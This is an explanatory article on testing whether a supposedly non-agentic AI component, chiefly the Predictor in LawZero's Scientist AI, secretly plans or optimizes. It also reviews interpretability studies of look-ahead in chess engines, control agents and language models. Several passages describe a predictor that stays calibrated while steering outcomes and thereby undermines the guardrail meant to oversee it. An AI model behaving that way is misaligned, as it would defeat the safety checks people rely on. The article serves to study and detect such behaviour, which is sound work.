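# Detecting planning or optimization in a component that was not meant to contain it

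## Systems built from modules, and what a leaked capability is

Engineers build many AI systems out of parts with separate jobs. In a robot, one part may interpret camera images, another may predict what happens next, and another may choose the movements. A *component* is a part with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an assigned job. *Planning* means choosing actions by forming candidate courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. Some designs confine planning to a single component, so that people can inspect the plans, limit them or switch the planner off. But training only adjusts a component until its outputs score well, however it produces them, so a neural network intended as a pure predictor may end up doing some planning internally. Researchers look for such planning using interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute.

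### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI design depends heavily on such a separation. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article by Be Giant. For now, outsiders can examine only the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an early version that joined a world model, which generates theories to explain data, to an inference machine that answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revised these parts and defined them formally.

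The central module is the Predictor. It takes a context *x* and a statement *y*, and returns a number between 0 and 1, written Q(*y* | *x*), that estimates the probability that *y* is true given *x*. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Training aims to make this estimate match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and reweighting them by how well they fit a fixed dataset. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

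A second learned part, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements relevant to the query, such as the steps of a proof sketch when the query is a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements too, and an average over several sets of them replaces the network's immediate guess. Bengio and colleagues use the letter Q for the full prediction, with or without the Explainer. A tester has to distinguish the two cases, because generating and weighing candidate statements is closer to search than a single pass through a network is. A test result means little unless the tester has specified which one was tested.

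The Scaffold handles everything that resembles action. It is code that calls the Predictor and other tools and controls what leaves the system. Each of its choices must follow explicit criteria that people have audited. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also assigns searching and tool use to this code. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a software patch. The Scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes installing the patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The deployment layer then compares these estimates with thresholds people set beforehand.

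The Predictor also serves as the Guardrail on its own answers. Before the Scaffold releases a prediction *q*, it asks for the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have specified, in two situations: one where it releases *q* and one where it releases nothing. With *c* for the deployment context, the quantity that counts is

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | *c*, release *q*) − logit Q(H | *c*, release nothing)),

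where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" in place of the number. LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30 percent, and the Scaffold withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the release were 1 percent, Δ would be about 3.7.

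The Scaffold acts while the Predictor makes predictions, and the whole system can still be an agent. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to call an untrusted model that pursues goals, with the Guardrail checking its proposals. They claim that one component has no agency, so a test of the whole system could not confirm or refute their claim.

A Predictor that steered outcomes would defeat the design, because every check uses the Predictor's numbers. If it underestimated harm in a pattern that favoured some result, the code would still work as written, so an audit of the code would not find the problem.

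Checking the accuracy of the forecasts would not necessarily help either. LawZero describes a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. Bengio and colleagues give a more exact toy example. A counter moves one step right or left at each tick. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the system has just published, provided that this lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range becomes correct once published. If a predictor gives 3/4 for "right" whenever the counter is below some target and 1/4 whenever it is above, the counter drifts toward the target by half a step per tick on average, and every forecast is perfectly calibrated.

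The rule in this toy case only compares one number with another, which is not planning. A tester may therefore establish either steering or planning without the other. Planning would make steering more flexible, since it could extend to situations for which training had supplied no fixed rule. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal property they require of training to exclude steering is difficult to certify from inputs and outputs alone. They also remain concerned that an optimizer inside the Predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the outputs that matter for safety.

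### Two designs that plan openly

Chess engines in the tradition of AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, combine a network with a search procedure. In Leela Chess Zero, the engine that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) analyses, the network has two outputs: a policy head, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. The planning is done by Monte Carlo tree search, which follows promising moves into future positions, has the network evaluate each new position, and carries that value back along the path to guide further exploration. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that search can correct the network's initial assessment, because a promising move may turn out to allow a strong reply. During training, the policy head learns to match the share of visits that the search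 gave to each move. The network thus learns to produce in one pass what the search found by examining many positions, and it plays strongly even with the search switched off. It might do so by recognising patterns or by some search of its own, and playing strength alone cannot show which.

TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot, is built from several modules. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it evaluates one candidate action. An encoder compresses the current observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A dynamics module takes the latent state and the candidate action and predicts the next latent state. A reward module then estimates the immediate reward *r*, and a value module estimates the return *v* to expect afterwards. The planner ranks the action by *r* + γ*v*, where γ, a number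 between 0 and 1, discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, an action with *r* = 1 and *v* = 5 scores 5.5 and ranks below one with *r* = 0 and *v* = 7, which scores 6.3. The dynamics module makes predictions for both actions but does not rank them. Other planners of this family compare whole sequences of actions. They roll each sequence forward through the model and execute the one with the lowest predicted cost, as *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) describes. The TD-MPC design also includes an actor, a network that outputs actions directly, which *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists beside the world model, so the planner is not the only component that produces actions.

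### What counts as a leak

A component has a *leak* when it contains a capability that the design assigns to another part or excludes from the system. The same capability can therefore be a leak in one component and an intended function in another. In TD-MPC2, comparing action sequences is the planner's job, so the same comparison inside the dynamics module would be a leak. Leela's policy head is designed to suggest moves, so it can suggest excellent ones without a leak. A search through future positions inside the network would be a leak, because the design assigns search to a separate procedure.

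The leaked capability may also be broader than planning. *Optimization* means searching or stepping through candidate solutions of any kind to improve a score, and planning is optimization over courses of action. For example, a predictor that internally fits a curve to its recent inputs is optimizing without planning.

A leak, as defined here, is not necessarily harmful. In Leela, it might just improve the chess play. In the Scientist AI, a Predictor that planned toward some outcome would remove the reason for trusting the Guardrail. The commentary *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises an intermediate case, an agent proposed by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun. The agent has a world model that predicts, an actor that searches for low-cost action sequences, a cost function, and a configurator that adjusts the other parts. The commentary predicts that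 such an agent would be comparatively easy to interpret because its plans are explicit, but questions how separate the modules' functions would remain. If the world model learned "implicit policies", meaning unstated rules for choosing actions, the explicit plans would no longer fully explain what the agent does. How probable this is depends on how engineers connect and train the parts.

### Representing a plan, receiving a plan, and planning

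Suppose a warehouse robot contains a predictor built to forecast where everything on the floor will be in ten seconds. A researcher finds that the numbers the predictor computes internally encode "left turn at aisle 4". That information could have got there in at least three ways.

A planned turn represented in a component may be part of someone else's plan. If a forklift driver is heading for aisle 4, a good forecast of the forklift's position requires some representation of the driver's route. A capable predictor of human affairs will contain many such representations. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest Predictor to model the planning and even the deception of others, and hold that it can do so without being an agent itself.

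Or the robot's planner may have supplied the turn, by passing the component a candidate route so that it can predict what would follow. Similarly, TD-MPC2's dynamics module receives a candidate action with every call, and the Scientist AI's Predictor receives the Scaffold's proposals as part of the query. Such a component can hardly make its predictions without encoding the plan, so finding the plan there is not evidence of a leak.

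Or the predictor may have generated several routes for the robot without being given any by another part, evaluated them and chosen the left turn. The predictor plans only in this case.

A network that predicts a planner's behaviour may need to do something very like planning itself. To forecast a chess master's next move with high accuracy, for example, it may well need to search through chess positions, which is a form of optimization. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predictions about the world from choices made to bring about a preferred outcome. The distinction is clear as a concept, but the computation inside a network might look the same in both cases. A tester who finds a search therefore still has to establish whose actions it ranks and what its result influences.

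### The tests in brief

The table defines the basic terms and the tests. Its invented examples all concern a small network that receives screens from a maze game and predicts the next one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One stage of a network's computation, which takes in numbers from earlier stages and passes new ones on | The maze network has eight layers, and layer 3 works on what layer 2 produced |
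| Activations | The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input | For one screen, layer 3 produces 512 numbers |
| Probe | A small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations | From those 512 numbers, the probe predicts whether the player will go left next |
| Stitching | Joining the early part of one network to the late part of another through a small trained layer | Layers 1 to 4 of the maze network feed the last layers of a network that chooses moves, and researchers measure how well the pair plays |
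| Activation patching | Replacing some activations in one run with those from another run, to see whether the output changes | A researcher copies layer 3's numbers from a screen with the exit on the left into a run with the exit on the right, and the predicted turn flips |
| Transplant | Moving a whole component from one system into another | Researchers put the maze network into a game-playing system that has no planner, and check whether that system now finds exits |
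| Ablation | Disabling part of a network to see what it can no longer do | With layer 5 set to zero, the network still predicts the walls but no longer the player's turns |
| False positive | A test flags a component that lacks the capability | A probe reads "left" only because another part supplied the move, and the tester reports planning |
| False negative | A test passes a component that has the capability | The network plans only in mazes larger than any the tester used |

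A false positive may lead engineers to discard or retrain a sound component. If the test instead misses planning or optimization in something like the Scientist AI, they would go on relying on a Guardrail whose estimates might serve some goal of the component under test.

A single result from the table seldom distinguishes between the explanations of the left turn at aisle 4. A successful probe is compatible with all of them. Patching can show that the information affects the output, but a route supplied by the planner would also affect it. A transplant separates the component from the original planner, but the new system may have abilities of its own. Whether a combination of results justifies saying that this component plans depends partly on how likely a leak was before anyone ran the tests.

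## How likely a leak is, given the wiring and the training

A component's connections to the rest of the system and what its training rewarded both affect how likely a leak is, and a tester can learn about each before running any test.

### Wiring

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether dividing a network into modules makes each module keep to its own job. They used networks small enough to control completely. Each network had two recurrent modules, whose neurons feed signals back to one another over several time steps. Every neuron was connected to all the others in its module, but only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between modules existed. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit.

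Given two digits, the network had to report the first if both were odd or both were even, and the second otherwise, so for 0 and 3 the correct answer was 3. The modules can divide this work if each recognises its own digit and sends the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. If a module also comes to encode which digit the other module received, the separation has partly failed.

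A standard measure of structural separation, Q, compares the connections inside modules with what random wiring would produce. For two equal modules of this kind,

Q = ½ · (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).

Q is 0 when all cross-connections exist and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when none do. With *p* = 0.1, Q is about 0.41, which counts as very modular. With *p* = 0.01, it is ½ · 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.49.

In the main experiment each module had 25 neurons, so *p* = 0.01 would leave about six of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained probes to read each digit from each module, ablated one module at a time, and computed how similar a module's activations stayed when only one of the two digits changed.

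For each measure, the researchers rescaled the scores so that chance was 0 and a perfect score was 1, then took the difference between a module's scores on the two digits. Suppose a probe reads the module's own digit with 91 percent accuracy and the other digit with 55 percent. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the module's specialization is 0.4. If the other module is equally specialized in its own digit, the network also scores 0.4.

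Specialization followed a similar trend on all three measures, remaining weak even with Q above 0.4 and rising sharply only as Q neared its maximum. A Q of 0.4 still allows about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, far more than one bit requires.

Specialization fell when both modules received both images, and when the two digits were often the same. In networks with shared inputs, it increased mainly when the modules were so small that neither could recognise both digits. Specialization also changed during a single run. While only one digit was visible, both modules began to encode it, and a burst of communication over many connections immediately reduced specialization. A tester may therefore get different answers from the same component a few steps apart.

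A predictor that shares its inputs with a planner, exchanges many signals with it and has spare capacity resembles the networks that specialized least. But when a probe finds the other digit in a module, the module may have received that information instead of working it out. The probe is also a trained network, and may do some of the recognition itself. Weak specialization is therefore evidence that information spreads between modules, but only weak evidence that one module has learned to do the other's task. Both modules also trained together on one goal, unlike a predictor that engineers train alone and then freeze.

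Training incentives can produce specialization that wiring does not. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a method that adds one objective to concentrate each input on a few groups of neurons and another to encourage different inputs to use different groups. The groups came to respond to different classes of input, and accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network. Forcing the weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. But the groups trained with the added objectives specialize by type of input, so a predictor could respond only to maze screens and still plan routes through them.

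### Functions that do not follow the neurons

Q counts connections between neurons, and a module's boundary in a wiring diagram encloses a group of neurons, so both can miss functions that are separate in some other way. Suppose one neuron carries *a* + *b* and another carries *a* − *b*, where *a* matters for one task and *b* for another. Both neurons serve both tasks, but adding their activations isolates *a* and subtracting them isolates *b*. This is possible because *a* and *b* occupy different subspaces, or directions in the space of all activations.

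In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such subspaces in recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. They compared a task that requires a response opposite to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They learned a transformation of the activations that separated the tasks, then set one part at a time to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their score is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with a minimum of 0. If the intended losses were 60 and 50 points and the unintended ones 10 and 15, the score would be 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.

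The score depended on the neurons' activation function. With softplus, ablating selected neurons gave a score of 0.59. With tanh, which flattens at both ends, the same procedure gave 0.00, and a search for a better grouping of neurons gave only 0.08. Rotating the activations first raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. The tanh network therefore had modules that an analysis of single neurons would have missed.

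The same pattern appeared in pretrained image and language models, but the evidence is weaker. In the image model Swin-Base, nearest neighbours in the "style" subspace shared a picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the "content" subspace. When the researchers could only sort neurons into groups, the ratio was 1.1. They did not ablate these subspaces, so the result concerns how the model stores information and does not show whether its functions depend on that separation.

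For a tester, a component's boundary is still where the engineers drew it, because that is the part the tester can remove, limit or replace. Planning inside the component may be spread over every neuron and still form a distinct subspace, so disabling neurons one by one could miss it or damage prediction at the same time. A subspace could also extend across two components, with half of a planning computation in each. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that share no computation, but a planner needs predictions, so planning may be harder to separate from predicting than their scores suggest. A flexible transformation could also make two computations look separate when they are not. Saha and colleagues report control experiments to check for this, and a tester who uses their method needs such controls too.

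### How training can put planning into a predictor

Neural networks learn through gradients, which indicate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. In a system of several modules, an error measured in one can change the parameters of another. In an agent like TD-MPC2, let *z* be the predicted next state, *v* the estimated return and *L* the value module's error. If θ is a parameter of the dynamics module, then, treating each quantity as a single number,

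∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*L*/∂*v* · ∂*v*/∂*z* · ∂*z*/∂θ.

Unless engineers block this path, training changes θ to improve the value estimate, even where the forecast of the next state was already accurate. The predicted state may then include information about which actions turn out well. This creates training pressure toward computations that help choose actions, although it is still not planning.

A stop-gradient blocks the path. It passes numbers forward as usual and prevents errors from changing anything upstream. Bengio and colleagues suggest one for the Scientist AI, dividing the training objective *J* into two parts:

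*J*(Q) = *J*<sub>past</sub>(Q<sub>past</sub>; *D*) + *J*<sub>future</sub>(Q<sub>future</sub>; sg(Q<sub>past</sub>)).

Here *D* is the fixed dataset, Q<sub>past</sub> covers the predictions that explain *D*, Q<sub>future</sub> covers predictions about what happens after deployment, and sg is the stop-gradient. Errors about the future cannot change the system's explanation of the past. Engineers can also mask gradients so that a kind of knowledge is stored only in chosen parameters. "Testing the component outside its system" covers this method.

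Rewarding a component for the effects of its outputs creates a more direct pressure. Reinforcement learning does this by design, but it can also happen by accident. Suppose a shop orders exactly as much stock as a demand forecaster predicts. The shop cannot sell more than it has, so when the forecast is too low, sales match it. If engineers retrain the forecaster on the sales figures, or keep whichever version had the smallest error in deployment, they favour low forecasts. A fixed bias towards low forecasts is enough to reduce the error here, but a component that plans would have an advantage where good results depend on a long series of outputs.

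Much training for prediction avoids this problem because the answers are fixed before the model guesses. For example, a language model that learns to predict the next word of an old book cannot change the book. But many language models are then trained further with rewards for answers people prefer, so a tester needs the history of every training stage, including how the engineers selected the final version.

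The third source of pressure is the subject matter, because predicting people who plan, such as chess masters, may require some internal search. Human text adds the risk that the network will imitate the goals expressed in it. Bengio and colleagues propose recording most text as "author A wrote X" and treating the truth of X as a separate, unobserved statement that the Predictor must assign a probability. A stated goal then becomes evidence about its author. They specify what this conversion must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it.

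### Does ignoring consequences keep planners out?

Bengio and colleagues call a training process consequence-invariant if it treats predictors alike when they differ only in which of several equally probable futures they would bring about. Formally, the condition covers every rearrangement σ of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The training objective must give a predictor Q and its rearranged version σQ the same value, *J*(Q) = *J*(σQ), and each training step must be as likely after the rearrangement as before it.

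Their example of a counter, whose moves right or left are influenced by published forecasts, shows that the condition excludes some steering but not all of it. Let *z* be the counter's position and *b*(*z*) the forecast probability of a move to the right, minus ½. Swapping right and left is one of the permitted rearrangements, so an invariant predictor must have *b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), and therefore *b*(0) = 0. A predictor that steers toward +5 publishes 3/4 at position 0, which gives *b*(0) = 1/4 and violates the condition. A predictor that steers toward 0 can satisfy it, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues impose the condition only on the training process, because a network with random initial parameters would almost certainly violate it.

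From this they argue that training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands of similar training error and prove that, at any training step,

P(dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> · R<sub>shell</sub>.

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous in any band before training. C<sub>bad</sub> is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and C<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C<sub>bad</sub> were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

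The proof takes only a few lines once C<sub>bad</sub> is assumed to exist, so the argument depends on whether both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R<sub>shell</sub> to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the full pattern would have a probability of 10<sup>−20000</sup>. They give this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is least plausible in the case that concerns a tester, because a single optimizer inside the network could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the training error.

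They expect C<sub>bad</sub> to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors as such. Any concentration would have to come from an accidental correlation with something training does favour, such as accuracy or coherence. This could happen if a general-purpose planner also improved predictions.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can currently be computed directly. They suggest training many networks from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none would not prove it. The bound also assumes that training does not reach error levels that had zero probability at the start. It covers only dangerous networks, and a leak may be harmless, so even a known value would not give the probability that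 a predictor plans.

A less formal argument for optimism considers which incremental changes gradient descent would strengthen. If the answers are already fixed, a network gains no accuracy by considering how its own computation affects the outside world, so training does not strengthen that tendency. It may well gain accuracy by searching for better ways to compute an answer. On this view, a predictor is likely to contain optimization but unlikely to contain an agent that pursues outside goals. The optimization would be mostly harmless, because its failures would be bad guesses. The predictor might still simulate a hostile agent in enough detail for that agent to exploit the system running it. Designers could reduce that risk by limiting the computation per query, shielding the system from hostile material early in training, and keeping it from emulating unfamiliar algorithms step by step.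 The argument is weaker for deep networks, whose intermediate calculations are hard to inspect, than for models built from explicit variables.

Critics reply that training can produce a property without rewarding it. If a goal-directed network were the simplest one that predicted well, gradient descent might find it even though its goals contributed nothing to accuracy. An agent that arose early might also persist even as the network got better at the training task. Defenders answer that a predictor does not need to plan in the real world, so a network without the machinery for such planning should be simpler at the same accuracy.

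The disagreement is largely about whether planning is a separate mechanism or requires little beyond good models and the ability to search. The answer probably depends on the data. Planning would be an unnecessary addition to a predictor of river levels. A predictor of human affairs already needs models of people's options, goals and expected results, and might need only a small change to apply those models to its own outputs.

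### A rough prior

None of the works discussed here measures how often trained predictors plan, so the tester has to set a prior by judgement. The tester should first state the exact claim, because "this network searches for good explanations" is more probable than "this network chooses outputs for their effects". The following features then raise or lower the estimate.

| Feature | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
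|---|---|---|
| Connections to the planner | None, or very few | Many, in both directions |
| Inputs and capacity | Separate inputs, little spare capacity | Shared inputs, ample capacity |
| Gradients | From its own prediction error only | Also from a planner or value module |
| Training answers | Fixed before the component guessed | Influenced by its outputs |
| Subject matter | Processes without goals | People or programs that plan |

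The maze network predicts the next screen. If engineers trained it by itself, on recordings of a player who moved at random, a tester might put the probability that it compares routes at 1 to 5 percent. If it learned from expert players and was trained together with a planner whose errors also updated its parameters, 30 to 60 percent would be defensible. These numbers are illustrative, and the ranges are wide because the evidence is indirect. In the second case, the tester should give a separate, lower estimate for the claim that the network ranks routes to influence what the system does, since it might compare routes only to forecast the expert's moves.

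The features in the table often occur together. Joint training, for example, usually comes with many connections, so counting each as independent evidence would make the estimate too high. Two people can separately record their estimates before they see any results. The range they use in the later calculation with the tests' error rates should be at least as wide as the gap between their estimates.

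## What must be shown before a component is said to plan

Researchers use the word *planning* for several different claims, so two testers can compare their estimates only if they mean the same one. Five of these claims concern information about future actions: that it can be read from the component, that the system uses it, that the component computes it, that it results from comparing alternatives, and that the component also produces it for new goals and situations. Several of these claims can be true of a network that does not plan.

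### Five claims about one left turn

Suppose the maze network is part of a game-playing system in which a separate planner is meant to choose the moves, using the network's predictions of the next screen. The player is three steps from a junction, where the left corridor leads to the exit and the right one is a dead end. The player later turns left, and the tester wants to know what the network contributed to that choice.

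The turn is *readable* if a probe predicts "left" from the network's activations more accurately than a similar probe does from the screen. The comparison is needed because a powerful probe can trace the corridors and find the turn itself, even if the layer merely holds a copy of the screen. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, found a similar shortcut while preparing an experiment on whether language models represent the paths they do not choose. The probe had to identify where the rejected path ended. In all 300 trial problems, that place had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program that only compared numbers would have succeeded.

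The turn is *used* if changing the information about it inside the network changes what the system does, for example if replacing "left" with "right" makes the player turn right. Information that can be read from the network may be an unused by-product. The network might predict the turn on every screen because the prediction helps at the junction. Three steps earlier, the next screen looks the same whichever way the player will turn, and the later layers may not use the prediction.

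The network *computes* the turn only if no other part supplied it. A turn received from the planner could also be readable and used, like the route passed to the warehouse robot's predictor. The tester has to show that the network still produces the turn when the planner's messages carry no information about it.

Even then, the turn may be a memorized habit. If the expert players in the training data always went left at junctions with this pattern of walls, the network may produce "left" whenever it meets the pattern. To claim that the network chose the turn by comparing alternatives, the tester needs evidence that the network evaluates both corridors and that the better value decides the turn. Showing that the network represents both corridors is not enough. As Sion notes, language models can hold information about correct continuations that they never produce, and finding that information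 with a probe does not show whether the model weighed the options.

The last claim is that the network does the same for *new goals and situations*. A heuristic tuned to the training goals would fail here. If the exit was in the top left corner of every training maze, the network might score each corridor by how directly it heads for that corner. It would compare two alternatives and choose the one with the better score, but it would still head for that corner after the exit moved.

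Moving the exit does not expose every shortcut. Sion points to successor representations, which are stored predictions of the places an agent will visit. Let *M*(*a*, *s*) be the expected number of visits to square *s* after turn *a*, with later visits counting for less, and let *R*(*s*) be the reward on that square. The value of the turn is

*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *M*(*a*, *s*) · *R*(*s*).

Suppose *M* for the left turn is 0.8 at the old exit and 0.1 at the new one, and *M* for the right turn is 0.1 at the old exit and 0.6 at the new one. With a reward of 1 at the old exit, left scores 0.8 and right scores 0.1. Once the reward moves to the new exit, left scores 0.1 and right scores 0.6. The network correctly switches from left to right without simulating either route. If someone then walls off the right corridor, the stored numbers are out of date and the network still chooses right.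 A tester should therefore change the layout of the maze as well as the goal.

A component can plan without succeeding at new goals, as a chess program does when it can pursue only checkmate. But a tester who uses only familiar goals and layouts will find it hard to tell whether the component is evaluating consequences or relying on a habit or a stored table.

### Published definitions

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies a demanding definition of planning to an agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts.

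Bush and colleagues point out that other fields define planning in much the same way. In classical AI, planning is a search for actions that lead to a goal, and in neuroscience it is the choice of actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Definitions in reinforcement learning usually add that the agent must consult an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement, and a tester looking for unintended planning should too, because a component that has learned to plan by accident may predict consequences without a separate part for doing so.

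Researchers who study language models tend to require less before they say a component plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning, which a model does not write out, by two conditions on the model's internal representation of a future word or concept. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce that word more than one position later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for that word.

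A claim of planning needs a causal test because being able to read a future word from a model is weak evidence. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. The backward condition, that the future word must affect the words leading up to it, excludes another easy case. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing later. But the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital, so the model need not have prepared for "Austin".

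Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn similar ideas into a procedure. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures the strength of one *feature*, which ideally corresponds to one concept. A feature counts as planning for a future token (a word or piece of a word) if it meets two criteria:

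- *Future-token encoding*: among all the tokens in the vocabulary, the future token is one of those the feature most directly promotes. The researchers look at the top ten.
- *Precursor influence*: suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the future token, and removes the future token from the output.

To suppress a feature, they subtract α*w* from the activations *x*, where *w* is the direction in which the feature writes and the positive number α sets the strength of the suppression.

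The table shows which of the five claims each definition requires. "Assumed" means the researchers studied a whole network, so no other module could have supplied the plan.

| Definition | Readable | Used | Computed here | Alternatives compared | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes, by evaluating plans | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Implied | Yes, for the future word and the words before it | Assumed | No | No |
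| Nainani and colleagues | Yes, in the top ten | Yes, for the future token and the tokens before it | Assumed, and the token must not be in the prompt | No | No |

The two definitions for language models describe *look-ahead*, the use of information about specific future moves or outputs when producing the present one. Look-ahead is weaker than planning because it doesn't require considering alternatives or predicting consequences. In a modular system, a tester who uses any of these definitions must also test whether the component computed the information itself.

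### Rhymes and short programs

Both language-model studies build on an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they injected features for a word of their choice, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always look ahead or because their method missed some features.

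Two candidate words were active at once, which is closer to comparing alternatives than either definition requires. The experiments show that the candidates influenced the line, but not how the model selected one.

Nainani and colleagues tried the same couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens contains about 42 million combinations of feature and position. Testing all of them would take too long, and the researchers narrowed the search in five steps:

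1. Find a small set of features that accounts for the next token, meaning that it preserves at least 60 percent of the model's original prediction when all other features are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep the features that encode a token appearing later in the output, and group those at the same layer and position that encode the same token. A group has about 50 members.
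3. Suppress each group at several strengths, regenerate the text, and check for precursor influence.
4. In each group that passes, work backwards to find the earliest position at which the look-ahead begins.
5. Test the remaining features immediately before the future token. Those that affect it only at that point count as *improvisation*.

The researchers label a feature "neither" if it encodes no future token. They use the label "can't say" for two ambiguous cases. In one, the future token already occurs in the prompt, so the feature may only reflect what the model has read. In the other, suppressing the feature produces nonsense, which could mean that they removed a plan or only damaged the model. They exclude these cases from their figures.

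The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with the sense of compulsion in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised the rhyme, which is a reasonable reading of one couplet. However, their autoencoders covered only part of each layer and were trained on the model before instruction tuning, so they may have missed some features.

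The researchers then ran the procedure on 60 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, all of which the instruction-tuned model could solve. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item and wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the "1" selects the second item. A feature for "1" was already active before the model produced the comma. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another exercise, suppressing a feature for a later "2" made the model replace a correct formula with a recursive shortcut that gave wrong answers.

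The procedure classified 24 of the 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Planning therefore accounts for 54 percent of the classified exercises but 22 percent of all 60. If the model had planned in every unclassified exercise, the share of all 60 would be 82 percent. In one ambiguous program, the future token was "for", which also appeared in the prompt. In another, suppressing a minus sign produced a stream of stray quotation marks.

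Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified exercises to the version without instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures were spread at random over the 24 exercises, all six would be in the planning group about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the planning exercises may simply have been harder. In some failures this version did look ahead, but to a wrong token. The researchers infer that instruction tuning improves the choice of target and does not create the ability to look ahead.

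A memorized phrase could pass both criteria. The sort key in the first exercise is a standard Python idiom. A model that had stored it as a unit might represent the "1" early and drop the whole phrase when someone suppressed that token. The experiment shows that a later token influenced earlier ones, but not that the model considered other ways to sort the list.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of influence in a simpler setting. They gave models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can choose between "a" and "an" reliably only if it has information about the noun that follows. Of the 458 nouns in the test, 353 take "a", so a model that always answered "a" would be right 77 percent of the time. They therefore scored the two articles separately.

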